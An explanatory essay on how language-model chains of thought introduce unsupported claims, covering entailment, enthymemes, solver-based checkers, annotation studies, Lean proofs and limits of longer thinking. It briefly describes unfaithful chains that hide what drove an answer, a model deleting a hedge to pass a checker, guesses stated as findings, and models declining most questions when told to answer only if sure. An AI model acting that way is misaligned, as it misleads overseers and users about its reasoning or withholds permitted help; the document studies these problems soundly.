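# How chains of reasoning add claims unsupported by their premises

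## What does it mean for a reasoning step to go beyond its premises?

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard training recipe to DeepSeek-R1. Developers first train the model on written examples, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. The resulting chains restate the problem, split it into parts, and go back over earlier attempts before settling on an answer.

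Much of the interest in chains of reasoning comes from the hope that people can check them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a correct answer alone gives little evidence about the procedure behind it, since a model may have memorised the answer or used a shortcut. People can inspect written steps even without access to the model's internals. The obvious thing to check is whether each step follows from the material before it. A step that doesn't follow may be a mistake, or it may be background knowledge that any competent reader would have supplied.

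### What the premises already contain

Premises entail a claim when the claim cannot be false while all of them are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) similarly describes the conclusion as holding in every possible world where the premises hold. The premises need not actually be true. For example, "All bridges float" and "the Forth Bridge is a bridge" entail that the Forth Bridge floats.

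To apply this to a chain of thought, one has to decide which sentences count as premises. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, divide the text into base claims and derived claims. The base claims, $C_1, \dots, C_n$, are the statements the chain starts from: the question, any documents that come with it, and the results that tools return. The derived claims, $C_{n+1}, \dots, C_{n+m}$, are the steps the model then writes. They take the base claims as given and don't check their accuracy. If every derived claim follows with certainty from all the claims before it, the chain is "hard-sound".

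Suppose a user asks about the condition of a bridge and supplies three base claims. Inspectors last examined the bridge in March 2019. Regulations require an inspection every five years. It is now June 2025. The model writes:

> It is fifteen months overdue. Overdue steel bridges usually corrode. So this one is probably corroded.

The base claims entail the first sentence, even though the number fifteen doesn't appear in the user's text. Five years from March 2019 is March 2024, and from there to June 2025 is fifteen months, give or take the days the dates don't specify. The arithmetic is not an extra premise, because it holds in every possible world and so rules none out.

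If a valid deduction only unpacks its premises, it seems unable to inform anybody. Philosophers call this puzzle "the scandal of deduction". Adding more steps doesn't change this. If the base claims entail the first derived claim, and the base claims and that first claim together entail a second, then the base claims alone entail the second. The same holds for every later step, so even a hard-sound chain of ten thousand steps adds nothing that its base claims did not already contain. Such a chain can still be very useful. Mathematical proofs work this way, and a user who wanted to know how late the inspection is learns the answer.

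### Steps that reach further

The other two sentences are of a different kind. All three base claims could be true of a stone arch. The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce called inferences ampliative when their conclusions go beyond what the premises contain. The main kinds are induction and inference to the best explanation.

Induction relies on observed frequencies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, so she probably speaks both. Inference to the best explanation doesn't need statistics. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and somebody has just seen them jogging together, one concludes that they have made up because that is the best explanation that comes to mind.

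Many writers call this second kind "abduction", although Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, points out that Peirce's own writings on abduction contain no notion of a best explanation. Peirce used the word for forming hypotheses rather than accepting them. A chain of thought can form a hypothesis with "Perhaps the bridge is steel" and accept it three lines later with "Since the bridge is steel", even if nothing in between justifies the change.

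New information can undermine an ampliative conclusion even if every original premise remains true. If we learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money matters to settle, the jogging no longer supports the conclusion well. Deductive conclusions don't have this weakness. If the user adds that painters recoated the bridge last summer, corrosion becomes much less likely, but the inspection is still just as overdue. Whether an ampliative step is good therefore depends on everything known, and a checker with only half the documents may accept a step that the other half would undermine.

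The inference to "this one is probably corroded" is reasonable in itself. It has the same form as the one about Louise: most things of a certain sort have a property, this is one of them, so it probably has the property too. But the base claims do not support the generalisation that overdue steel bridges usually corrode, or the claim that this bridge is steel. No sentence in the chain states that second claim, but the conclusion needs it. One sentence has thus added two new claims, and the conclusion about corrosion rests wholly on them. That conclusion is a propagated error, a step that follows correctly from an earlier step that was itself unsupported or wrong.

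For that reason, earlier steps may count as premises only if they are supported themselves. An unsupported step is a derived claim that the base claims and the supported earlier steps neither entail nor make probable. The words "make probable" allow for legitimate induction but leave it somewhat vague how probable is enough. This definition gives a yes-or-no verdict, which You and colleagues replace with a score between 0 and 1.

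### How new content gets in

Suppose the user had named the bridge. The model's training text may have included an article about it, and "steel" may come from there. It would then be a recalled fact, part of the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model can produce from training without consulting a source. The fact may well be true, but it isn't in the base claims, so a reader who wants to confirm it has to look elsewhere.

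Common sense supplies a second kind of addition. The chain connects a late inspection to rust, which makes sense only with some link that the chain leaves unstated. The link is presumably that a bridge nobody inspects doesn't get repainted, since paint is what keeps steel from rusting. Most such links are more obvious. *VeriCoT* (2025), which presents a system for checking chains with a logic solver, gives the example "a father is a parent".

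An argument that leaves a premise or a conclusion unstated is an enthymeme. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) traces the idea from Aristotle, who had in mind a syllogism with one proposition missing, to a looser modern reading in which the speaker expects the audience to fill the gap and the argument holds unless there is evidence to the contrary. One tweet quoted in the paper gives the wish to have babies some day as a reason to refuse a COVID vaccine. The missing premise, that the vaccine causes infertility, is false, but readers have to supply it themselves to follow the tweet, and so may accept it without checking it.

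Gaps like this are hard to locate. Pastor and Oostdijk worked with 1,482 tweets, each judged by five annotators, who often disagreed about whether anything was missing. The classifiers they fine-tuned reached an F1 score of only about 0.67 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect), regardless of the amount of data. Tweets on vaccines and immigration are a difficult test, and the guidelines counted only controversial omissions. But people also disagree about uncontroversial omissions. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, mention two annotation projects that disagreed over whether "A part of something is present in that something" was a necessary step.

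The textbook chapter *The Problem of Missing Premises* rightly separates filling a gap in an argument from noticing it. Several different premises can usually fill the gap, and a trivial one always can. For example, "if the inspection is overdue, the bridge is probably corroded" repairs the argument but explains nothing. Language models are good at producing candidates. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), the model DeepSeek v3.2 wrote one, two or three intermediate premises to connect a stated premise with a claim. For the evaluation, the same method also generated premises that contradicted the claim or were irrelevant to it. A fluent completion is therefore easy to produce and gives little reason to believe the added premise.

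A reasoning step can also add a guess. The user gave no corrosion rate for overdue bridges. If the model has none from training either, "usually" is a guess stated as a finding. The sentence would read the same if a large engineering survey supported it. A false or baseless claim that the model presents as known is a hallucination, though usage of that word varies. Lee and Hockenmaier found that some researchers reserve it for text that the source material does not support, while others also include nonsensical steps.

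The last way a step can go beyond its premises is through a mistake in copying or calculation. An example from You and colleagues, adapted from Lee and Hockenmaier, starts with the equation $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$. The chain miscopies the fraction as $3/5$. Cross-multiplying should then give $5x = 9x - 21$, but the chain miscalculates and gets $5x = 9x - 20$. The final step, $x = 5$, follows correctly from that line, but the two earlier errors make it wrong, since the correct value is 14. In the bridge case, a chain that copied 2019 as 2016 would conclude that the inspection was fifty-one months overdue.

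Errors of this sort contradict either the user's text or the rules of arithmetic, so a careful comparison can expose them, but the claim "This bridge is steel" contradicts neither.

### Supported, true and faithful

A claim that its premises don't support may still be true, because its truth depends on the world rather than on those premises. You et al. give the example of "Sarah lives in Philadelphia", which does not follow from a short story about Sarah putting on her running shoes. The story doesn't contradict it either.

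Faithfulness is different again, because it concerns whether a chain of thought reports what actually led the model to its answer. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing this by changing a step that ought to affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes. The word causes confusion because, according to Lee and Hockenmaier, its most common meaning in the field is consistency with the question and the earlier steps. "Supported" already covers that meaning, so "faithful" is best kept for the first sense.

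Each of these properties can hold without the other two.

Suppose the records are wrong and inspectors actually came in 2023. The base claims still fully support "fifteen months overdue", but it is false. If the user had also mentioned a colleague's remark that the inspection was fifteen months late, and the model took its answer from that remark, then the chain is also unfaithful, because the date arithmetic it shows played no part in producing the answer.

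A claim can be true even when the base claims don't support it. For example, a model might conclude that a bridge is corroded, and the bridge might really be corroded, though the base claims give no reason to think so. The user's gloomy phrasing led the model to that answer, but the chain never mentions it.

The model may instead miscopy 2019 as 2016, work out fifty-one months from it, and base its answer on the result. The claim is false and unsupported, but the chain accurately records how the model reached its answer. This is the most useful of the three cases for anyone trying to fix the system, because the chain shows the mistake.

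A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are valid. Lee and Hockenmaier note that chains with invalid steps and correct answers are easy to find in olympiad-level mathematics. Checking the logic of the steps also does not show that the model relied on them. Establishing that requires experiments on the model itself.

### When adding content is the right thing to do

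Two dates and a regulation are not enough to establish whether a bridge is sound, and a user who asks about its condition wants the model to add something beyond them. A rule against every ampliative step, meaning any step whose conclusion goes beyond its premises, would forbid medical diagnosis and most of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on argument, many scholars of argument now regard deduction as the exception in human reasoning, though some still defend it as the standard for judging arguments.

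The encyclopedia's entry on abduction gives the discovery of Neptune as an example. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had predicted from Newton's theory and the assumption that there were no further planets in the solar system. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently suggested that there was an eighth planet. The observations of Uranus didn't entail one, but astronomers could check the suggestion, and they soon found Neptune. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects to such reasoning on the grounds that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be "the best of a bad lot". His objection applies with some force to a chain of thought that considers only one explanation.

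A better chain about the bridge might read: "The material is unknown. If the bridge is steel, and if nobody has repainted it since 2019, corrosion is likely; the maintenance log would settle both points." This adds at least as much new content as the original, but the wording marks each addition as uncertain, and the user knows to check the log. In the original, "usually corrode" is stated as flatly as "fifteen months overdue", so a reader can't tell from the wording that only the overdue figure came from the dates. A consistency check alone would not reveal this difference. VeriCoT keeps a candidate premise only if it is compatible with what the chain has already established, and both "the bridge is steel" and "the bridge is concrete" would pass.

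## How often do written steps fail to follow from what they rest on?

Counting unsupported steps requires a reliable way to identify them. Human readers fill small gaps without noticing. A language model can score how well the earlier text supports a step, but somebody then has to decide whether to trust the score. A logic solver, a program that searches for a way to make all the formulas in a set true together, is stricter than either. Solvers can't process English, so somebody first has to formalise each step, or translate it into a logical language. In the solver studies below, language models did the translating, and their mistakes affect the counts.

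### Testing a step against its own negation

To test whether premises $S$ entail a claim $C$, a solver searches for a situation in which the premises and the claim's negation, $\neg C$, are all true. If no such situation exists, the premises entail the claim, which logicians write as $S \models C$.

In the bridge example, the last inspection was in March 2019, the rule requires one every five years, and the current date is June 2025. These premises entail that the inspection is overdue, because they can't all be true if "the inspection is not overdue" is also true. They don't entail that the bridge is steel, because they could all be true of a stone arch.

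The test doesn't work if the premises contradict one another. Suppose a second document dates the last inspection to 2021. No situation makes both dates correct, so none makes both dates and any further sentence correct. The solver would conclude that the bridge is steel, and also that it isn't. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, therefore run the solver on the premises alone before they test a step, and don't count the step as supported if its premises are inconsistent. Anyone checking a chain against real documents needs the same precaution, because documents often disagree about dates.

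A solver used in this way tests only whether the premises entail the conclusion. It would reject the conclusion that Louise, the Flemish college student, speaks both Dutch and French, because she could be among the 4 per cent who don't. But the premises support that conclusion by making it probable, so some of the steps the solver rejects will be good inductive steps.

### How VeriCoT checks a chain

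VeriCoT goes through a chain in order and keeps a set of formulas that it treats as established, which starts empty. A language model translates each step into a formula, declaring new terms only when the existing vocabulary isn't enough. The solver then compares the formula with the established set. The step fails if the set contradicts the formula and passes if the set entails it. Often the set does neither, so a language model proposes premises that might make the formula follow, drawn from the question, the documents or common sense. The system discards any that conflict with the established set, adds the rest, and tests the step again.

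The worked example in *VeriCoT* is about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. He was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. According to a document, a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies.

The chain begins by restating Charlie's birth year and living arrangements. The established set is still empty, so it doesn't entail this step. The language model then finds the same statement in the question and adds it as a premise, and the step passes.

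Next comes "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". The birth year alone doesn't entail this, because no formula yet connects ages with birth years. The language model proposes a premise from common sense, that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year:

$$\forall x, y.\ \mathit{age}(x, y) \le y - \mathit{birthYear}(x)$$

With this premise, the solver can do the subtraction, and the step passes. The third step is the rule that a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so it entails this narrower rule. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows without further premises.

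A failed step gets one of three labels. "Contradiction" means the step contradicts the established set. "Ungrounded" means the system found no consistent premises that would entail the step. "Untranslatable" means the language model could not express the step in the solver's language. *VeriCoT* says that a step giving Charlie's age as at most 15 would have been labeled a contradiction. By these definitions, it should be labeled ungrounded, because the age rule implies only that he is at most 18, and a ten-year-old would satisfy both statements.

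One real failure in the paper's appendix comes from ProofWriter, a collection of artificial puzzles made of short facts and rules. The question is whether the mouse visits the rabbit, and the chain correctly concludes that it does. The mouse eats the tiger, so by one rule the tiger visits the mouse, so by another the mouse is big, and big things visit the rabbit. The chain also includes the claim that no other animal eats anything, which the checker marked as ungrounded. The conclusion doesn't depend on that claim, which is also false, since the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. The checker missed the contradiction because it loads a fact only when it has a use for it, and it had not yet loaded that one.

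The checker marked one biomedical chain of reasoning as contradictory. The chain addressed whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. It stated that the pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and concluded that large therapeutic molecules pass through them. These statements contradict each other only if such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, a premise the checker had added as common sense. The premise sounds right, but the verdict depends on it, and it came from the same kind of source as the chain.

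The untranslatable case is a tax-law chain containing the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The solver's language cannot express a mere possibility. Given feedback about the failure, the model deleted the remark, and the revised chain passed. The careful version of the bridge chain, which includes "corrosion is likely", would fail for the same reason. Training a model to pass this kind of check could teach it to drop its hedges.

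### What the pass rates measure

*VeriCoT* reports results for chains by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on questions from ProofWriter, BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and LegalBench-SARA (questions on United States tax law). The table compares the full system with a variant that generates no premises, and in both cases a chain passes only if every step passes.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
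|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 340 | 367 |
| Chains that pass without generated premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that pass with generated premises | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among passing chains, without | 100% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Right answers among passing chains, with | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

A chain can fail without containing invented content, so a pass rate of 3.3 per cent does not mean that nearly 97 per cent of the chains invent something. In the variant without generated premises, steps that rest on a document or on common sense need only be consistent with it, but steps that draw an inference must follow strictly from what is already there. The step that gives Charlie's age would fail because nobody had written down how ages relate to birth years, and any step containing "might" would fail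 too.

The jump from 3.3 to 45.2 per cent doesn't measure new content either. The full system starts from an empty set, so the premises it generates include sentences from the user's own question, such as Charlie's birth year. Some generated premises, such as the rule about ages, do add content, but others only restate base claims in a new notation.

Much of the failure seems to come from how the model wrote its steps. After each failed check, the model received the result and could revise its chain. With these revisions, the pass rate for the variant without generated premises rose from 3.3 to 30.7 per cent on ProofWriter, from 2.9 to 29.7 on BioASQ and from 0.6 to 16.1 on LegalBench-SARA. The share of right answers barely changed, and on ProofWriter it fell from 75.8 to 72.4 per cent. Most likely, the model spelled out links it had left unstated and cut unnecessary remarks. The pass rate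 also depends on the checker. Two other methods that used solvers passed 14.8 and 10.0 per cent of chains on the ProofWriter questions, and 1.5 and 5.9 per cent on BioASQ.

For all these reasons the failure rates overstate how much unsupported content the chains contain. The pass rates can understate it, because a generated premise has to be consistent with the established set but doesn't have to be true. *VeriCoT* concedes that "The sky is purple" would qualify. The paper therefore had language models rate the premises. Depending on the test set, 87 to 96 per cent of the premises attributed to the question or documents were rated as supported there, and 84 to 93 per cent of the common-sense premises were rated acceptable. Around a fifth of the common-sense premises were rated unnecessary. On BioASQ, where premises from the documents scored lowest, about one in eight lacked proper support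 in the text. If these faults were independent, a chain resting on five premises from these documents would have about an even chance of including at least one unsupported premise. An overseer who reads the list of premises still has to decide what makes one acceptable.

The paper calls the share of right answers among passing chains "precision", which could mislead because it doesn't directly measure whether the steps follow. Without generated premises, the figures rest on only about thirteen chains on ProofWriter, ten on BioASQ and two on LegalBench-SARA. With generated premises, passing is clearly a good sign on ProofWriter, where 94.1 per cent of some 180 passing chains had the right answer, against 75.8 per cent overall. The advantage on BioASQ is three percentage points, which is two or three answers among 86 passing chains. On LegalBench-SARA it is about four answers. ProofWriter is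 the only test set whose puzzles contain every fact and rule the solver needs, so one would expect the method to work best there.

### The same test on human reasoning

Ansari and Liza ran such a test on people's reasoning, using P-FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles with solutions written by human annotators. In every step, the annotator states a conclusion and cites the premises or earlier steps it is based on. A language model, o3-mini, translated the conclusions, with instructions to copy any mistakes faithfully and fix nothing. The solver then tested each conclusion against only the cited premises.

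Of 386 human-written derivations, 202 (52.3 per cent) passed. Another 11 had no failed steps but never established the required answer. Individual steps passed more often. The solver tested 1,305 steps, and 1,075 followed from what the annotator had cited. Because derivations averaged between three and four tested steps, a failure rate of under a fifth per step was enough to make about half of them fail.

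Ansari and Liza then retested the 230 failed steps against all the premises of each step's puzzle, and 191 of them followed. In one puzzle, the first premise describes Heinrich Schmidt as a German politician and the second as a member of two parliaments. The annotator validly concluded that some German politician had belonged to both parliaments, but cited only the second premise.

The two researchers compared the English with the formulas by hand for the remaining 39 steps. They found 21 reasoning errors, 11 translation errors and 7 errors in the dataset's formal premises.

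One of the reasoning errors starts from the premise that the song "As It Was" by Harry Styles is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the twelfth century. The annotator inferred that it is neither. This inference is invalid because the premise is true even if only one of the two descriptions is false. The song is not from the twelfth century, which may be why the error is easy to miss.

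In one case, o3-mini mistranslated "Wildfeed" as the name of a thing, when in the dataset it is a property that something can have. As a result, the annotator's step that Wildfeed is a program no longer followed from the premise that states it. In one annotation error, Bob is a businessman in the English premise but only a business person in the official formula.

Of the 230 failures, 83 per cent were missing or mismatched citations, 9 per cent were bad reasoning and 8 per cent came from the translation into formal language. The reasoning errors made up 1.6 per cent of all the steps tested. A failed check against cited premises is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a claim lacks support. It becomes much better evidence once somebody has searched the remaining premises and compared the translation with the original. VeriCoT's premise generation performs such a search, so a step that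 it still labels ungrounded is more like the 39 other failures than the 191 citation failures. But it searches with a language model, which may overlook a premise.

These proportions may not hold for a model writing about tax law. P-FOLIO puzzles are short, and their premises are meant to determine the answer. Ansari and Liza also had to discard many puzzles because, of the 763 with readable formulas, 354 had formal premises that did not entail the official answer. The final count of 18 cases therefore probably understates how common faulty formalisation is.

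A bad translation can also let a step pass when it should fail. In a random sample of 50 passed steps, 46 translations were faithful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 81 to 97 per cent. Three others were stronger than the original English. This doesn't make the pass wrong, since whatever supports a stronger claim also supports the weaker one, but later steps may rely on the added content. Only one translation changed the meaning in a way that might have produced a false pass.

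### Unsupported steps behind right answers

Human judges can assess steps that no solver could translate. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had annotators examine 2,044 steps in 437 chains by ten models. The questions came with passages of text, and a step counted as good if the passages stated it or it followed from them. Of the chains with at least one bad step, 49.5 per cent still reached the right answer.

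The proportion of bad steps ranged from 29 per cent on a set of civil-service exam questions to 49 per cent on questions comparing Wikipedia entries. These figures don't show how often bad steps normally occur, because Pham and colleagues made the test hard by picking chains on which three AI judges disagreed. Over the full collection of 160,000 chains, all three judges agreed on 79 per cent of steps. A bad step can still be true. On the Wikipedia questions, the most common error, at 46 per cent of the total, was a claim with no support in the passages. This category includes both fabrications and outside knowledge that may be accurate.

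The 49.5 per cent figure is the share of chains with a bad step that still reached the right answer. A user who has received a right answer wants to know the reverse, which is how often right answers come from chains with a bad step. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to very hard physics questions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models independently looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled their disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16 per cent) had a false step.

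Most of the false steps did little damage. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the answer. The argument for the right answer failed in only two solutions. In one of these, the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was correct because the mute's added mass lowers the frequency.

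Yeadon and colleagues counted false steps but not plausible steps that lacked support, so the rate of unsupported steps in the same solutions could be much higher. Their labels are also somewhat uncertain, since the two groups of judges agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 per cent of cases, and the author had to rule on 16 of the 24 labels that matter most here.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a count by Mahdavi and colleagues in which older models did far worse. When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer to problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad, its reasoning was fully correct in only 12.5 per cent of cases. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was zero, and for the three newer models on physics it is 84 per cent. Both the problems and the marking differ, so we can't attribute the whole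 gap to progress, though marking probably doesn't explain all of it.

Abandoned errors are especially common in long chains by reasoning models, because these chains contain many false starts. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) maps which steps of a chain depend on which, and finds that most wrong steps in such chains contribute nothing to the final answer. The model backtracks, corrects itself, or drops an assumption it was only trying out. The mapping was automatic, but missed links accounted for only a tenth of the cases in which a wrong step seemed to go unused. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also pick the correct option despite faulty working.

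Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, told four models the right answer in advance. The models' own chains of reasoning improved consistently on only one of four sets of questions, which suggests that uncertainty about the answer does not fully explain bad steps. Being told the answer also made no significant difference to how well the models spotted wrong steps in a given solution in 11 of 12 comparisons.

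### Proofs in which every step must be accounted for

Mathematicians can hold proofs to a stricter standard with a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof down to the axioms and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular one among mathematicians, a proof may use only axioms, definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked. Someone proving in Lean that the bridge is corroded would have to state "the bridge is steel" as a hypothesis of the theorem, where every reader could see it.

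Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much work for most purposes. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about twenty years of human work, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026, Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in eleven days.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even an approximate answer is hard to compute. That proof and some of the others came with Lean certificates, but almost nobody had understood any of the results yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the written paper nearly impossible to read without AI help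 and its citations often irrelevant. In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean.

Lean can check 17.4 million lines, which no person could do by reading them. Lean is itself a program and has had a soundness bug, which could let a false proof through, but the more common risk is that the theorem is stated wrongly. Somebody has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a false two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and all $n \ge 3$. This fails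 because the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

That mistake would be noticed quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the proof would then succeed. Sometimes the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. Xena counts about 38 such cases among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 instead. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers and never claimed that it covered the main theorems.

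Even when the formal statement is right, Lean checks only the formal proof, not the prose beside it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two for OpenAI's result that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written argument. The theorem can still hold, since a model translating a proof may produce a different one that compiles, but Lean's check doesn't show that the written steps are valid. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No method can therefore work for every text, though a specialist can still check a particular statement.

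Checking the definitions that a formal theorem depends on can be a long task. The company Axiom now has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by AI. According to the Xena post, its author had, as of November, met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem with them.

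## Where does new content come from when no new evidence arrives?

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of the engineer who designed the bridge, and the model has no documents and no search tool. It writes a long chain of thought and answers "14 March". The question doesn't contain that date. Perhaps the training text did, or contained something that implies it, and the model has recalled it. Otherwise the model has made it up. More thinking doesn't open up another source, and Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, prove a theorem to that effect. (Test-time scaling means letting a trained model do more computation before it answers.)

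### A limit on what thinking can add

The theorem concerns "arbitrary facts", which nobody can work out from general patterns. Each question has a finite list of candidate answers, all equally likely to be right, and the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a thousand other engineers' birthdays doesn't help in working out this engineer's.

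How much a model holds about such a fact can be measured in bits. With $m$ equally likely candidates, the uncertainty about the answer $A$, written $H(A)$, is $\log_2 m$ bits. For a birthday with 365 candidates, that is 8.51 bits. The mutual information between $A$ and something else, $B$, is the amount by which learning $B$ reduces the uncertainty:

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B)$$

A person's birth certificate gives all 8.51 bits needed to identify their birthday among 365 days. A letter that mentions only the quarter of the year they were born in gives about 2 bits, and somebody else's birth certificate gives none.

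The true birthday can influence the model's answer only by a particular route. It affects the training text, which shapes the trained model $\hat p$. The model then produces a transcript $T$, which is everything it writes while thinking, and the final answer $\hat R$ comes from the transcript. The data-processing inequality states that information about $A$ can get lost along such a route but can't increase:

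$$I(A;\hat R) \le I(A;T) \le I(A;\hat p)$$

The second inequality is the important one. Every line of the transcript depends only on the question, the earlier lines, the trained model and chance. Once training has fixed the model, the true birthday has no effect on how likely any transcript is, so the transcript can't contain any information about the birthday that the model lacked. This also holds if someone asks the model a hundred times and takes the most common answer.

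Fano's inequality turns the limit into a minimum error rate. In bits, it is

$$\Pr[\hat R \ne A] \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p) + 1}{\log_2 m}$$

If the model has no information about the birthday, its error rate is at least $1 - 1/8.51$, or 88 per cent. With 3 bits of information, the minimum falls to $1 - 4/8.51$, or 53 per cent.

The first figure is generous, since a blind guess would be wrong 364 times in 365. Whether a model can reach the second depends on what its 3 bits consist of. A model with one leading date that is right 47 per cent of the time holds about 3 bits and just meets the bound. A model that has narrowed the year to 46 equally likely dates also holds about 3 bits, but its best guess is wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and thinking can't make it as accurate as the first model.

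The bound counts "I don't know" as an error. To separate refusals from false answers, Zhao and colleagues show that the share of questions answered wrongly is at least the share answered minus $(I(A;\hat p)+1)/\log_2 m$. The subtracted term is about 12 per cent for a birthday the model has no information about. So a model that answers 20 per cent of such questions gives wrong answers to at least 8 per cent of the full set, and one that answers 90 per cent gives wrong answers to at least 78 per cent. The theorem doesn't predict how often a model will answer.

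### What the limit leaves open

Many answers are not arbitrary, because they follow from facts the model already has. The theorem still applies, but it doesn't prevent the model from reaching these answers, since the model has all the information it needs. As in the scandal of deduction, a chain of reasoning can still be useful by working out what that information implies.

For one question in the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work out who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the summary of its reasoning breaks off at the new birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the Prime Ministers of the period and correctly answered Harold Wilson. Zhao and colleagues call such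 questions compute-limited and questions like the birthday one information-limited.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on statements of the form "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but with made-up names so that the model could not have seen the facts before. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to think about what it had learned. On questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as a model given the whole training set in its prompt. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that it had never practised thinking about.

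Reversing a fact was much harder. The model had learned descriptions of fictional celebrities by name, and had to supply the name when given a description, such as the free-diver who swam with the Kraken. In a successful chain, it listed names one at a time, recalled who each person was, and rejected those who didn't match, including a hoverboard racer, a choreographer and a geologist. This works only if the right name comes up and the model recalls its description accurately. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, and Chaudhry and colleagues call the model's checking of its own facts brittle.

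### Fourteen models with longer to think

Zhao and colleagues studied the effects of longer thinking by testing 14 reasoning models from 2025, without search, on three sets of questions. SimpleQA questions each ask for one obscure fact, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. FACTS Parametric has questions like those people type into search engines. FRAMES requires combining facts, as in "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" The researchers told 12 of the models to answer only if sure. They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those models declined over 80 per cent of questions when given it.

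Commercial models have settings that control how long their reasoning runs. For most of the open models, the researchers appended the word "Wait" whenever the chain was about to end, to prolong it. They defined hallucination as a wrong final answer, so a false statement inside a chain didn't count if the answer was right. They reported hallucinations as a share of all questions.

Accuracy barely moved for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens and got no more questions right. Gemini 2.5 did improve, by over six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, but the smallest budget had often cut its reasoning short. Wrong answers changed more:

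| Model | Change in wrong answers on SimpleQA with longer thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 |
| GPT-5 mini | over +15 |
| o3-mini | +12 |
| GPT-5 | +9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | over +5 |
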